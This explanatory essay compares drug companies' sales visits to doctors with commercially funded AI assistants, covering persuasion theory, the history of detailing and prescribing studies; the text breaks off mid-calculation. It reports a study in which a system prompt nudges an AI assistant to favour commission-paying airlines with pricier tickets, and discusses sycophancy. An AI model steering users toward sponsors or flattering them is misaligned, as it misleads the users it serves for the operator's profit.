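# How commercial incentives can turn AI assistants from informing to persuading

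## What separates informing from persuading, and who pays the advisor?

AI assistants are systems built on language models that answer questions, give advice or act for a user. Operators, the companies that deploy these assistants and set their instructions, increasingly earn money from what users go on to buy. Medicine has a much longer history of advice from sellers. Drug companies send sales representatives to doctors' offices to present their products, a practice called detailing, and researchers have long studied how those visits affect prescribing. Their work is relevant to the newer question of what moves an AI assistant from helping people decide to steering their decisions, and what can limit that shift.

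In an ordinary detailing visit, a pharmaceutical representative drops in, usually without an appointment, and brings a study of a new drug or a head-to-head comparison with a competitor's drug. Doctors and pharmacists described such visits in *Characterizing the interaction between physicians, pharmacists and pharmaceutical representatives*, a 2017 interview study. Many of them considered the material evidence-based, though some complained that representatives dwelt on benefits and neglected side effects.

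*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests a comparable case for AI assistants, in which a traveller asks for a flight. In the experiment, a language model receives the user's request and a list of flights. The company that runs the model earns a commission on certain airlines and has suggested, without insisting, that the model give them priority. The sponsored ticket costs nearly twice as much as a non-sponsored one for an equivalent trip.

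Neither the representative nor the assistant has to say anything false to make the sale.

### Informing, persuading and manipulating

Both advisors have to leave things out, since nobody can tell a doctor everything about a drug in ten minutes. *'Sneaky' Persuasion in Public Health Risk Communication* (Brown, 2024) distinguishes informing from persuading by how the speaker chooses what to include. Someone who informs gives a picture she believes is accurate and balanced, and includes what the listener would find relevant given his own values. She may still recommend something. Someone who persuades wants a particular result, such as a prescription or a purchase, and chooses reasons that lead to it. In *GPs' perceptions of their relationship with the pharmaceutical industry*, a 2021 interview study, a family doctor described the information from representatives as "cherry-picked".

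Accurate numbers can be used to spin information. Brown describes a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by 25% and carries a 0.1% risk of liver injury. Both figures can be correct, but the first is relative and the second absolute. For a patient with a 2% risk of a heart attack, a 25% cut lowers that risk by half a percentage point. Oxman, Fretheim and colleagues (2022), in *Health communication in and out of public health emergencies*, list other ways to spin true information, including playing down uncertainty about the benefits and leaving out relevant alternatives. They also point out that the gap between informing and persuading varies with the decision. It is small for measles vaccination, where the advantages plainly outweigh the drawbacks and a balanced account leads most people to the same decision as persuasion would, but wide for breast cancer screening, where the balance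 is unclear for some women.

Philosophers disagree about where manipulation begins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into three families: influence that bypasses a person's reasoning, trickery that leaves them with a false belief or another faulty mental state, and pressure that stops short of coercion. One well-known account, from Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, equates manipulation with hidden influence, which a person isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Nagging and guilt trips are hard to explain on that view, because people notice them. This objection has less force when the view is applied to paid advice. According to the encyclopedia entry, exaggerating one option's merits probably works best on someone who believes the speaker means to be objective, and a traveller who doesn't know about the commission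 is in that position.

Persuasion and manipulation can overlap, and Brown thinks it unhelpful to insist that they can't. She objects to "sneaky" persuasion, which passes for information. A buyer expects a used-car salesman to talk up the car but would expect more candour from a friend. *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (2022) reports experiments in which readers with negative or neutral prior views found balanced messages more trustworthy than persuasive ones. A seller therefore has a commercial reason to sound balanced, as a friend would.

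Doctors at least know who employs the sales representative, although companies try to make this less obvious. In *Following the Script* (2007), Shahram Ahari recalls what his sales training taught him about dinners with doctors: "The physician is eating with a friend. You are eating with a client." Users of an AI assistant are less guarded from the start. The word "assistant" implies someone on their side, as Wu and colleagues note, and users seek information or practical guidance in nearly half of all exchanges with such systems.

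A conflict of interest is a situation, and it exists whether or not anyone gives in to it. The standard medical definition, in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, has three parts: a primary interest such as the patient's welfare, a secondary interest such as money, and circumstances that create a risk of the second unduly influencing judgment about the first. Doctors often protest that they would never let a gift sway them. The National Academies reply that this misses the point, because outsiders can't reliably establish motives, many clinical decisions are close calls with respectable reasons on several sides, and influence may work without the person noticing. The definition also applies well to AI assistants, because we can see that an operator earns more from one answer than from another without settling whether its language model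 has motives.

### Persuading a doctor who reasons perfectly

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) proved in *Bayesian Persuasion* that persuasion works on ideally rational listeners as well as careless ones, which makes it a larger problem. Their example involves a prosecutor and a judge, but the same numbers would work for one about a drug.

Suppose a drug suits 30% of patients with some complaint, and the doctor can't tell which ones. She considers a wrong prescription as bad as a missed one, so she prescribes only when the drug has at least a 50% chance of suiting the patient. With no further information, she never prescribes. The drug company earns the same from every prescription. It may design a test but must report each result truthfully. A perfect test would lead her to prescribe for 30% of patients.

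The company can do better with a blurred test. It designs one that reads "suits" for every patient the drug does suit, and also for 3 in 7 of the others. Among 100 patients, 30 get a correct "suits". Of the remaining 70, 3 in 7 is another 30, and they get the same reading. The doctor works out what a "suits" is worth:

P(drug suits, given the reading "suits") = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

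That meets her threshold, so she prescribes for all 60. (At exactly 50% she is indifferent, and the model assumes that she then does what the company prefers. A false-reading rate just under 3 in 7 gives almost the same result without this assumption.) She has made no error, and she knows that the drug suits only 30% of patients and that the company designed the test to sell as much as possible.

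The company can give a false "suits" reading to at most 3/7 of the patients the drug doesn't suit. Any more, and a "suits" reading would be right less than 50% of the time, so the doctor would stop prescribing altogether. In general, the highest share of patients for whom she will prescribe is the share the drug suits divided by her threshold, here 0.3/0.5, or 60%. If she required 75% instead, prescriptions would fall to 40 in 100 patients, and the company would have to cut false readings to 1 in 7 of the patients the drug doesn't suit.

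Without any test, the doctor treats nobody and is right about 70 patients in 100. With the company's test she is again right about 70, the 30 she rightly treats and the 40 she rightly leaves untreated. With a perfect test she would be right about all 100. By her own standard, then, the company's information has done her no good, and the company gets the whole gain. This also explains why people can argue for so long about detailing, the practice of sending sales representatives to visit doctors. Some commentators hold that representatives give doctors important information about drugs, and others that the information is unbalanced and harms prescribing. *Characteristics and Impact of Drug Detailing for Gabapentin*, a 2007 study of sales visits for one drug, sets out both positions. Both are right in the example, because the test gets the drug to 30 patients who needed it and would have missed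 it, but also to 30 it doesn't suit.

The 40 negative readings are all true, and because the test sometimes counts against the drug, the doctor has reason to believe a result in its favor. Kamenica and Gentzkow describe a car salesman who tells some customers that a model is wrong for them and so earns the trust of the rest. An advisor's willingness to admit drawbacks is therefore poor evidence that the advisor is only informing.

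The model's strongest assumption is that the company can't hide or distort a result. Clinical trials come fairly close to this, since major medical journals require researchers to publicly register a trial before they enrol anyone. A conversation in a doctor's office is much less constrained. But Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the outcome stays the same if the company may withhold results, provided that the doctor knows the test's design and can verify whatever the company does claim. They also show that no other form of communication would gain the company more from a rational listener, so sixty per cent is the most it can achieve with this doctor. If detailing leaves real doctors systematically worse off than hearing nothing would, that suggests limits in their reasoning, as Kamenica and Gentzkow infer about persuasion in general.

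The doctor in the example also has only one source. She is exactly indifferent between prescribing and not prescribing to patients who test "suits", so even a little independent evidence about them would improve her choices. In *Frequentist Persuasion* (2025), the listener has to learn from a limited sample how far to trust the sender, and a little of this uncertainty can lead the sender to reveal more than in the 2011 model. An outside analyst can in principle detect this kind of persuasion. *Revealed Bayesian Persuasion* (Mensch, 2025) gives the conditions under which a record of choices is consistent with a hidden sender of this type, but the analyst must know the truth in each case, which here means knowing which patients the drug really suited.

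### Where an operator can shape the answer

A drug company can obscure the facts when it designs a trial or writes a sales pitch. The operator of an AI assistant can do so at three points, none of which is visible in the assistant's answer.

A language model first learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. Developers then train it further, often through reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, people or other models score them, and the procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely. If raters prefer flattery, the model drifts towards flattery, a tendency called sycophancy. If scores rose with sales, the model would drift towards answers that sell.

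The system prompt contains the operator's standing instructions, which the model receives before the user's question and which users normally don't see. An operator can rewrite it in minutes without retraining the model.

Software can also retrieve passages from the web or a private database and add them to the model's input before it answers. The model may summarise those passages faithfully and still mislead if someone with a stake in the answer chose the collection. Wu and colleagues put the commercial interest only in the system prompt, and they note that retrieval, memory and the use of outside tools need their own measurements.

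### Who pays, who decides and who bears the cost

Every way of paying an advisor has this problem. *Conflict of Interest*, the book that contains the National Academies' definition, observes that every major method of paying doctors can set their income against their patients' interests. The methods differ in which decisions bring in money.

| Arrangement | Who pays for the advice | Who decides | Who bears the cost of a poor choice | When income and good advice part |
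|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailing | The drug company | The doctor | The patient, and whoever pays for the drug | Another drug, or none, would be better |
| Assistant funded by subscription | The user | The user | The user | The user would do better to log off, or to hear something unwelcome |
| Assistant funded by advertising | Advertisers | The user | The user | The best answer leaves the advertisers out |
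| Assistant funded by commission | The seller, for each sale | The user, or the assistant if it buys on the user's behalf | The user | A cheaper product, or no purchase, would be better |
| Assistant for doctors, funded by a drug company | The drug company | The doctor | The patient, and whoever pays for the drug | Another drug, or none, would be better |

Subscription seems to create the least conflict of interest, because the person who pays also gets the advice, but it still rewards the operator for keeping people subscribed. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that a conflict exists wherever what keeps users engaged differs from what is good for them, and that it is hard to spot because each answer can look helpful on its own. This argument is about incentives and doesn't establish that any particular subscription service gives worse advice.

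Google extended ads to the AI-written summaries in its desktop search in May 2025, and OpenAI began piloting ads in ChatGPT in January 2026, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026). How much ads affect advice depends on what the advertiser buys. A labelled box beside an answer leaves the answer unchanged, but a paid mention inside the answer alters it. Hiding the payment may break American law. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive advertising, which Wu and colleagues note includes a ranking that looks objective but fails to disclose that it depends on payment. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) points out that a conversational assistant owes its user no fiduciary duty, the legal obligation to put a client's interests first, and warns that it could favour an advertiser without the user's knowledge.

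Commission comes closest to the mathematical example. The operator earns money only if the user buys, whatever the product's merits, so it has the same stakes as the drug company in the blurred test. For this reason, *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) argues that a general-purpose assistant should stay on the buyer's side, and that merchants who want a salesperson should run a separate agent with an openly commercial role. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that an operator loses users when it loses their trust, so it has some long-run financial incentive to consider their welfare. The strength of that incentive depends on whether users ever find out that a cheaper flight was on the list.

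Even that check is weaker in detailing, because the doctor chooses the drug but the patient takes it, and the patient or an insurer pays for it. A traveller who overpays for a flight at least sees the fare. On the other hand, the doctor has years of training and can consult other sources, while the traveller may have asked the assistant to avoid searching any further. An assistant that a drug company funds for doctors has the same problem as detailing, since the doctor decides and the patient lives with the result.

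## How did drug sales visits move from teaching doctors to selling to them?

Drug companies sent salesmen to doctors before the companies had much to teach. In about 1869 Silas Burroughs joined John Wyeth & Brother, a small drug maker in Philadelphia, as a traveling "detail man", the older name for a sales representative. A few years later the firm began making compressed pills, medicinal powders pressed into tablets by machine. Church (2005), in *The British Market for Medicine in the late Nineteenth Century*, judges these products harmless but of questionable medical value, like nearly all similar products then on sale.

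Burroughs knew his subject. He had studied pharmacy and written his thesis on compressing medicinal powders. In 1878 he moved to London as Wyeth's overseas agent. Henry Wellcome, later his business partner, told him that nobody else could "place articles before the profession as intelligently as you can". But the Wyeths found him expensive and hard to manage, and an agency abroad cost them little.

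These dates count against the historian Jonathan Liebenau's view that detailing grew out of scientific progress. He argued that American-style detail men appeared in Britain because the biological medicines of the mid-1890s were so technical that companies needed someone to explain them to doctors. Church doubts this, because Burroughs was already promoting much simpler goods there more than fifteen years earlier. Burroughs worked in a crowded market where looking modern helped a product, and he sent his to the *Lancet* for testing and a write-up. Church's evidence shows that a company could want detail men without having any difficult science to explain, but it comes mostly from one man and his firms, so it can't rule out that other early companies saw their visits as instruction.

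### More new drugs than a doctor could follow

Burroughs's customers could still buy many medicines without seeing a doctor. *The great American medicine show revisited* dates the emergence of the modern prescription drug in the United States to between 1938 and 1951. Companies selling these drugs now had to win over doctors. The medical historian Jeremy Greene, interviewed in Hill's *The future of the pharmaceutical sales rep* (2013), says this happened just as the industry was turning to patented inventions. Companies wanted trained men in doctors' offices, but Greene says these men were at first nervous about teaching doctors how to do their job.

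Many doctors welcomed detail men, the salesmen who visited them for drug companies. *Towards a Greater Professional Standing* recounts that the number of drugs pharmacists dispensed rose by more than half during the 1950s, while the share of prescriptions they mixed by hand fell from 25% in 1950 to under 5% in 1960. Doctors now had to choose among factory-made products, and new ones kept arriving. One doctor wrote in 1954 that detail men were "by and large, fine fellows" who told him things he wouldn't have cared to read if they had come by mail. The American Institute of the History of Pharmacy's *Dose of History* quotes him alongside a satire from the same decade, whose stock characters include "The Teacher", a detail man who assumes that the doctor he's visiting hasn't opened a journal since graduating.

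Drug companies needed to sell new products quickly. *The Field Salesman* (Wieland, 1963), a doctoral thesis on drug salesmen, cites an estimate that more than half of the very successful drugs reached peak sales within six months of going on the market. Firms therefore planned visits in periods of six to eight weeks, each devoted to chosen products. At least one firm made its salesmen memorise the presentation, and one had them recite it to doctors.

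Greene (2004), in *Attention to ‘Details’*, used training manuals, company newsletters and memoirs to trace how drug salesmen and their managers recast selling as a "professional service" within medical education, with close attention to etiquette. Wieland found that few firms openly called these men salesmen and that "Professional Service Representative" was a common title. A 1949 US government job definition described the detail man as "promoting the use of the product rather than selling it", which was literally true because the doctor bought nothing. But Wieland also noticed that firms increasingly wanted their men to take orders, from hospitals for instance, and to go beyond their "classic function" of communicating information. The idea that detailing began as teaching and drifted into selling was thus already current in the early 1960s.

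Others could have supplied the digest, but Brody (2009), in *New Work on History of Pharma Influence*, describes how two sources withdrew between about 1945 and 1960. The American Medical Association (AMA) stopped giving doctors scientific analyses of new drugs, and academic medicine left the continuing education of practising doctors to industry. Brody also summarises *Keeping Modern in Medicine* (2009), by Greene and Scott Podolsky, on the academic doctors who objected. Most of these critics came from infectious disease and clinical pharmacology. Their opponents included prominent doctors with financial interests in medical publishing or advertising, who thought that the companies had found a fast, modern way to get news to practitioners and that academics should welcome it. The pharmacologist Louis Lasagna was at first a critic but largely changed sides.

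### The Senate hearings and the profession's own income

In the late 1950s Senator Estes Kefauver, chairman of the Senate's antitrust subcommittee, assembled the first extensive case against the drug industry. He charged that patents kept prices excessive, that heavy marketing pushed up costs and prices, and that most new products worked no better than established ones (Gagnon and Lexchin, 2008, *The Cost of Pushing Pills*).

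The last charge weakens the teaching defence, because a doctor has little to learn about a drug that does what an older one did. According to figures from the hearings, cited by Wieland, 59 companies introduced all 417 of the genuinely new chemical substances that appeared in the decade to 1958, and another 1,312 companies introduced none. Marple (1963), in *A Study of Sales Compensation in the Ethical Pharmaceutical Industry*, found that detail men often competed with rivals who sold the same product under another brand name. They could still tell a doctor about the drug, but they could give no medical reason to choose their brand.

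The industry replied by citing doctors' opinions. Austin Smith, president of its trade association, told the subcommittee about a 1958 survey sponsored by the AMA. In it, 68% of doctors named the detail man as their most important source of information on new products and new uses of old ones, and 87% rated detail men competent or very competent. These answers are good evidence that doctors relied on the visits, but weaker evidence that the information was sound. *Following the Script* reports a much later survey in which about three quarters of doctors found representatives' information useful but only 9% called it very accurate.

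The AMA had financial interests of its own. Its journal took in $34,000 from advertising in 1899, according to *Rockefeller, the Flexner Report, and the American Medical Association*. A few years later *An Ugly Fight*, a hostile editorial, put the journal's income at a quarter of a million dollars a year, though this figure deserves some caution because the editorial defended the makers and sellers of proprietary medicines. Another hostile editorial, *After All, What?!* (1910), mocked the association for printing pages of colourful drug advertisements while assuring readers that its chemists had looked into the products.

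At that time, the association at least claimed to check. According to Brody, in the postwar years it gave up the analyses, tried to keep control over accrediting doctors' further education, and eagerly let drug companies pay for that education. The timing doesn't prove that money led the association to give up the analyses, but doctors lost an independent source of advice just when they most needed one.

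### How selling got stronger

Marple and Wieland surveyed 28 drug firms with a grant from an anonymous company in the industry. Only two of the firms paid their experienced detail men a salary alone, while twelve paid trainees that way. The most common arrangement for experienced men was salary plus commission, followed by salary plus bonus. When managers decided what a man should earn, 24 firms looked at the growth of his total sales and only six at how well he had covered his calls. None of the main pay criteria measured whether doctors had learned anything, although some firms assessed product knowledge in their formal evaluations.

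In 1961, firms were paying for persuasion that they could measure only roughly. Managers used sales results more than any other measure in formal evaluations, but they also considered them the most prone to serious error, because they couldn't easily tell which territory a sale belonged to. A detail man talked to a doctor, the doctor wrote a prescription, and a pharmacist filled it, but the manufacturer saw only an order from a wholesaler.

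Prescription records solved this. *Following the Script*, which grew out of conversations between the former representative Shahram Ahari and the physician Adriane Fugh-Berman, sets out how the trade worked by the mid-2000s:

1. Pharmacies sold their prescription records to data companies. The largest of these, IMS Health, obtained records on about 70% of the prescriptions filled in community pharmacies.
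2. The records left out patients' names and might identify each doctor only by a number.
3. The AMA licensed out its master file of American doctors, which allowed the data companies to match the numbers to names. Its database products brought in more than $44 million in 2005, of which an unknown part came from this licensing.
4. Drug companies bought the result, ranked doctors from one to ten by how much they prescribed, and followed each one's use of their own and competing drugs over time.

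Representatives could now see whether a visit had worked. Ahari said that when a doctor agreed to prescribe a drug just to end the visit, he could check on his computer whether she had kept her word, and doctors who hadn't could expect badgering. Kathleen Slattery-Moschkau, another former representative, recalled in *What Can We Learn from Medical Whistleblowers?* that she and her colleagues knew "to the dime" what doctors were prescribing. Companies also used the data to decide where to spend. Specialists wrote relatively few prescriptions but got plenty of attention, because family doctors tended to continue whatever a specialist had started.

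Companies had given doctors samples since Burroughs's time, and data made the samples easier to target. Doctors liked them because they could start treatment at once, test whether a patient tolerated a drug, or help someone who couldn't pay. Companies wanted to get doctors into the habit of prescribing a drug, and gave out samples of only their most heavily promoted drugs, which were usually the most expensive. A doctor who used samples to cover a whole course of treatment cost the company a sale. One industry tracking program was designed to find "oversampled" doctors and move the supply to "high-opportunity prescribers".

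The gifts doctors received also depended on how much they prescribed. By the 1970s, as AIHP describes, detail men were giving many doctors mugs, pens and pocket protectors printed with drug names, a practice that lasted until the industry voluntarily banned it in 2009. They reserved silk ties and golf bags for high prescribers.

Companies also tailored the pitch to each doctor. Representatives noted the doctor's family, hobbies and the objects in the office, and entered them into a database afterwards. They offered friendship to friendly doctors. With sceptical doctors, Ahari brought a journal article that answered their doubts about his drug, pretended not to understand it, and asked them to explain it to him. He then asked them to try the drug in cases that followed from their own explanation.

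Ahari had sold drugs for Eli Lilly and later testified as a paid expert in defence of a New Hampshire law against selling prescription data, so he was not a neutral source. But others describe much the same methods. Slattery-Moschkau's training included "personality profiles", and *Qualitative insights into promotion of pharmaceutical products in Bangladesh* reports that a multinational company there sorted doctors into types such as "directing" and "thinking". Its representatives called gathering personal details "history taking", the term doctors use for interviewing a patient. Greene traces many of the industry's market research methods to the practices of individual detail men. On that view, the database stored on a large scale the kind of information that good salesmen had always remembered.

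The sales forces themselves grew enormously.

| Year | Sales representatives in the United States | Doctors per representative | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 11,727 | 18.8 | Marple |
| 1961 | 16,350 | 14.6 | Marple |
| 1995 | 38,000 | not given | *Following the Script* |
| 2002 | up to 80,000 | not given | Sears |
| 2005 | 100,000 | about 6 | *Following the Script* |

Marple's figures are estimates scaled up from his sample, and the later figures come from the trade press, so small differences mean little, but the overall growth is not in doubt. Because representatives skipped doctors who prescribed little, the ratio in the mid-2000s was closer to one representative for every 2.5 doctors they targeted.

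By then the visits had become very short. A market researcher quoted in the trade magazine article *What's Up Doc?* (Sears, 2002) estimated that representatives failed to see the doctor on 35% of their calls, and that 85% of the meetings they did get lasted less than two minutes. As many as five representatives from one company might call on the same family doctor. Industry executives regretted that the job had shrunk to delivering reminders, but they kept sending representatives because, as the same researcher put it, "more reps mean more prescriptions".

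Doctors later lost some of their control over which drugs patients got. By 2013, Hill reports, companies also had to persuade health plans and the managers of drug benefits. Still, promotion to health professionals remained a huge business. *The United States Food and Drug Administration and Prescription Drug Promotion* gives an estimate of more than $18.5 billion for 2017.

### Was detailing ever mainly education?

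The industry's defence is old and has some force. W. C. Abbott, who edited and published a medical journal, gave an early version in a speech that *Bon-Bons* quotes. He argued that excellent remedies are neglected because nobody has spent the time or money to investigate them, and nobody will if a rival can copy the result at once. Health Action International's *Pharmaceutical Sales Representatives* (2019) records a later version, that promotion benefits society by making doctors aware of untreated conditions. It also notes how much time and effort a doctor would need to verify what representatives say. This is a serious difficulty, because a doctor who had that time would have less need of the visit.

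Canada's drug manufacturers made the fullest case that sales representatives were professionals. *Drug Detailing in the Hospital* (Chan and Einarson, 1991) presents that case alongside the critics'. The manufacturers' association objected to the image of slick salesmen who trick doctors. It cited a code requiring "full and factual information" and a year-long correspondence course in subjects such as anatomy and pharmacology, with a pass mark of 75%. However, most firms didn't require the course. A typical recruit had a science-related degree and got two to four weeks of specific training before starting sales visits.

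Joel Lexchin, a Canadian physician, responded to the industry in *Doctors and Detailers* (1989) and other writings. Chan and Einarson report that he collected numerous cases of wilful deceit and misconduct by sales representatives and concluded that doctors shouldn't see them at all. These cases can't show how common misconduct was, so on their own they wouldn't justify turning every representative away. Chan and Einarson also cite Elina Hemminki's research, which found that representatives always presented their own product as the drug of choice and seldom discussed side effects or reasonable alternatives. This finding supports Lexchin's conclusion better because it describes ordinary visits.

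Fugh-Berman and Ahari argue that if detailing were an educational service, companies would provide it to all doctors, not just those who affect market share. But a company with real news about a heart drug would also start with the doctors who treat the most heart patients. One industry article used the term "hidden gems" for doctors who prescribed little but whose habits would change after effective marketing. Targeting these doctors is harder to reconcile with teaching, because companies were to choose them for how easily they could be persuaded, regardless of what they needed to know.

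People still disagree about whether detailing is meant to teach doctors or sell to them. *Mapping the Influence of Commercial Detailing on Prescribing Decisions*, a recent review, defines commercial detailing as profit-driven promotion but describes the fundamental objective of detailing as helping doctors make better-informed choices. The evidence favours the view that companies wanted sales from the start and used information to get their salesmen in to see doctors. Burroughs was a salesman with a pharmacist's training, and the "professional service" of the 1940s and 1950s was an existing sales job presented in a new way. The information was often real, and doctors at mid-century badly wanted it, but education was probably never the main purpose.

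Companies were already selling to doctors in the 1870s, so the history doesn't support the idea that teachers turned into salesmen. Once drugs became prescription-only, companies had to sell them through doctors. After the war, so many new products appeared that doctors wanted summaries, and companies provided them while the AMA and academic medicine stepped back. By 1961 nearly every company tied its representatives' pay to sales, though it could trace those sales only roughly. Prescription records later let companies trace sales to individual doctors and target samples, gifts and friendship accordingly. Sales forces grew until a busy doctor had perhaps a minute for each representative, enough time to accept a brochure and sign for the samples.

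## Does contact with drug companies change what doctors prescribe?

Contact with drug companies does change what doctors prescribe, though probably by less than a simple comparison suggests. Doctors who see sales representatives, go to company meetings or accept company meals prescribe more of those companies' drugs than other doctors do. Part of that gap exists because companies seek out doctors who already prescribe heavily. Studies that account for this still find that spending on a drug rises by around 4 or 5% after its maker gives the doctor something, most often a meal.

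### Five reviews, many of the same studies

*Information from Pharmaceutical Companies and the Quality, Quantity, and Cost* (Spurling, Mansfield and colleagues, 2010) reviewed 58 studies that compared doctors' exposure to company information with their prescribing. Of the 29 that looked at sales visits, 17 found that visits were associated with more prescribing of the promoted drug, six found this on some measures but not others, five found no clear link, and one used no statistical tests. None found that visits were associated with less prescribing. Almost every study of prescribing quality found either lower quality among doctors with more exposure or no detectable difference.

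Only two of the 58 studies were randomised trials, and neither tested ordinary selling. In a British trial, a local health authority instructed representatives to promote lansoprazole, a cheaper alternative to the drug omeprazole. In a Canadian one, a university department trained representatives to teach doctors about antibiotics for ear infections. Prescribing barely changed in either trial. In another case, a regulator made the main manufacturer of the painkiller propoxyphene warn doctors about its risks, partly through representatives' visits. Use of the drug had been falling by about 8% a year, and it continued to fall at the same rate. So a visit alone evidently isn't enough to change prescribing. Spurling and colleagues think that company information may have little effect on prescribing when it isn't designed to increase sales. These cases fit that idea but can't prove it, because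 they differ from ordinary sales visits in too many other ways.

In *Association between physicians’ interaction with pharmaceutical companies and their clinical practices*, Brax, Fadlallah and colleagues (2017) looked only at practising doctors and their direct contact with drug companies, such as visits, gifts and sponsored courses. In 15 of the 19 studies they reviewed, contact was consistently associated with inappropriately high prescribing, poorer choices of drug or higher costs. The other four had mixed results. They were able to combine six studies, which gave an odds ratio of 2.52 (95% confidence interval 1.82 to 3.50).

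That doesn't mean two and a half times as many prescriptions. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose that 10% of doctors without company contact prescribe a certain drug:

odds without contact = 0.10 / 0.90 = 0.11

odds with contact = 0.11 × 2.52 = 0.28

share of doctors with contact who prescribe it = 0.28 / 1.28 = 22%

If half of the doctors without contact already prescribed the drug, the same odds ratio would mean 72% among doctors with contact.

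Fickweiler, Fickweiler and Urbach (2017), in *Interactions between physicians and the pharmaceutical industry generally and sales representatives specifically*, judged their 49 studies too different to combine, but concluded that contact affects prescribing and probably makes it less rational. Mitchell, Trivedi and colleagues (2021), in *Are financial payments from the pharmaceutical industry associated with physician prescribing?*, looked only at payments, which in this research include meals and gifts as well as cash. Their 36 studies contained 101 separate analyses. Doctors who received payments prescribed more in 89 of these analyses, including at least one from every study. In 25 studies, doctors who received more also prescribed more, and nine studies found evidence that the payment came before the increase in prescribing. Mitchell and colleagues think these patterns suggest that payments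 cause doctors to prescribe more.

The most recent review, *Mapping the Influence of Commercial Detailing on Prescribing Decisions* (2026), covers 23 sources and reports that detailing makes doctors more likely to start prescribing a brand. But it is a scoping review, so it maps the research without estimating effect sizes or establishing causes. Its sources include the reviews by Brax and colleagues and by Fickweiler and colleagues. The Brax review also shares at least nine older studies with the review by Spurling and colleagues. The five reviews mostly agree, but because of this overlap their agreement is much weaker evidence than five independent confirmations would be, and the same flaw could affect all of them.

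### Companies choose whom to visit

The most likely flaw is selection. Companies use prescription records to choose whom to visit, so a doctor may get lunch because she already prescribes a drug. Carey, Daly and Li (2024) point out in *Nothing for Something* that more than half of the 36 studies in Mitchell and colleagues' review didn't account for this. Selection could also explain why larger payments go with more prescribing. If a company spends most on its biggest prescribers, payments and prescriptions will rise together even if the lunches have no effect.

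Since August 2013, American drug companies have had to report nearly all their payments to doctors, and a public database lists the doctors by name. This gives researchers much better data than they once had. Between 2015 and 2017, 67% of all American doctors received something, according to I.M. Matters' *Pharma payments associated with increased prescribing, systematic review finds* (2020). The sums are usually small. *Physician Payments from Industry Are Associated with Greater Medicare Part D Prescribing* (Perlis and Perlis, 2016) found that half of the doctors with any payment in 2013 received $138 or less, although the average was $1,750.

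*Association between industry payments and prescribing costly medications* (Sharma, Vadhariya and colleagues, 2018) matched records of industry payments to doctors with prescriptions under Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for older people. It examined six expensive branded drugs with cheaper alternatives that worked about as well. One of them, Vimovo, combines the painkiller naproxen with esomeprazole, which makes naproxen easier to tolerate. Sixty tablets had a list price of $2,259, while the two ingredients bought separately came to about $231. Doctors who had received a payment from Vimovo's manufacturer had about six times the odds of prescribing it.

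That figure is already adjusted for each doctor's specialty and how much she prescribed of that type of drug. Sharma and colleagues found markedly stronger links between payments and prescribing before they made these adjustments. A doctor who treats a lot of arthritis has more use for an arthritis drug, and its maker has more reason to visit her. But researchers can adjust only for recorded differences, and Medicare's public files don't show, for example, which doctors were already keen on new drugs.

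A better approach is to follow the same doctors over time. Suppose Dr. Allen writes 20 prescriptions a month for a drug and Dr. Baker writes 10. The company buys lunch for Allen but not for Baker. Afterwards Allen writes 23 a month and Baker writes 12. The lunch seems to have added 11 prescriptions a month if we compare Allen with Baker, but only three if we compare her with her earlier self. Baker's prescribing also rose by two, perhaps because an encouraging trial came out, so the best estimate of the lunch's effect is one prescription a month. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It works if, without the lunch, Allen's prescribing would have risen by as much as Baker's.

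Carey and colleagues used this method to study cancer drugs that doctors give by infusion or injection, using Medicare records for more than 20,000 doctors from 2014 to 2018. Of the payments they studied, 97% were meals and 90% were worth less than $35. They tracked doctors who received a payment for a drug after at least a year without one. Before the payment, these doctors' spending on the drug had moved in line with that of doctors who never received a payment for it. Their spending jumped in the month of the payment, stayed up for about ten months, and averaged 4.1% above its usual level over the year. Carey, Ethan Lieber and Sarah Miller (2021) had earlier found a 5.2% rise for drugs under Medicare Part D, which covers medicines that patients take themselves.

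Average spending was $1,002 a month for each doctor and cancer drug, so a 4% rise came to about $41 a month, or $490 a year. The data covered one in five patients in traditional Medicare, which suggests roughly $2,450 a year in extra sales across all of them, before counting patients with other insurance. The company spends little on the meal by comparison, though it also has to pay the representative.

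Because this study required a year without payments, it left out doctors whom companies pay regularly, so its results apply best to occasional contact. Doctors could also have prescribed more because they happened to see more suitable patients just after a company bought them lunch. The steady trend beforehand makes that less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Grennan, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch?*, dealt with selection differently, by using differences in payments that had nothing to do with a doctor's own prescribing. Some academic medical centres had adopted conflict-of-interest policies, which indirectly affected payments to some doctors more than others. For one important class of heart drugs, Grennan and colleagues found that some doctors respond to payments much more than others, and that companies target the responsive ones. Companies therefore don't select doctors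 only for how much they prescribe, and we can't expect payments to have the same effect on doctors picked at random as on those the companies chose.

Influence between colleagues causes an error in the opposite direction. If Allen comes back from lunch and recommends the drug to Baker, Baker's prescribing rises too, and subtracting Baker's increase hides part of the lunch's effect. Spurling and colleagues warn that studies may miss drug companies' influence for this reason. Leila Agha and Dan Zeltzer (2022) studied how payments affect the spread of blood thinners through networks of doctors. According to Carey and colleagues, Agha and Zeltzer found that marketing also increased prescriptions for patients who had a medical reason not to take the drugs.

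### From visits to prescriptions

Natalie Mizik and Robert Jacobson (2004) estimated how many new prescriptions one sales visit produces, from records of 74,075 American doctors and three drugs that they didn't name. Spurling and colleagues give their results:

| Drug | New prescriptions per visit | 95% confidence interval | Visits per new prescription |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.56 | 0.80 to 2.23 | 0.64 |
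| B | 0.32 | 0.22 to 0.43 | 3.11 |
| C | 0.153 | 0.11 to 0.20 | 6.54 |

Say that the maker of drug C has its representatives visit 1,000 doctors once a month for a year. That makes 12,000 visits:

12,000 × 0.153 = 1,836 new prescriptions

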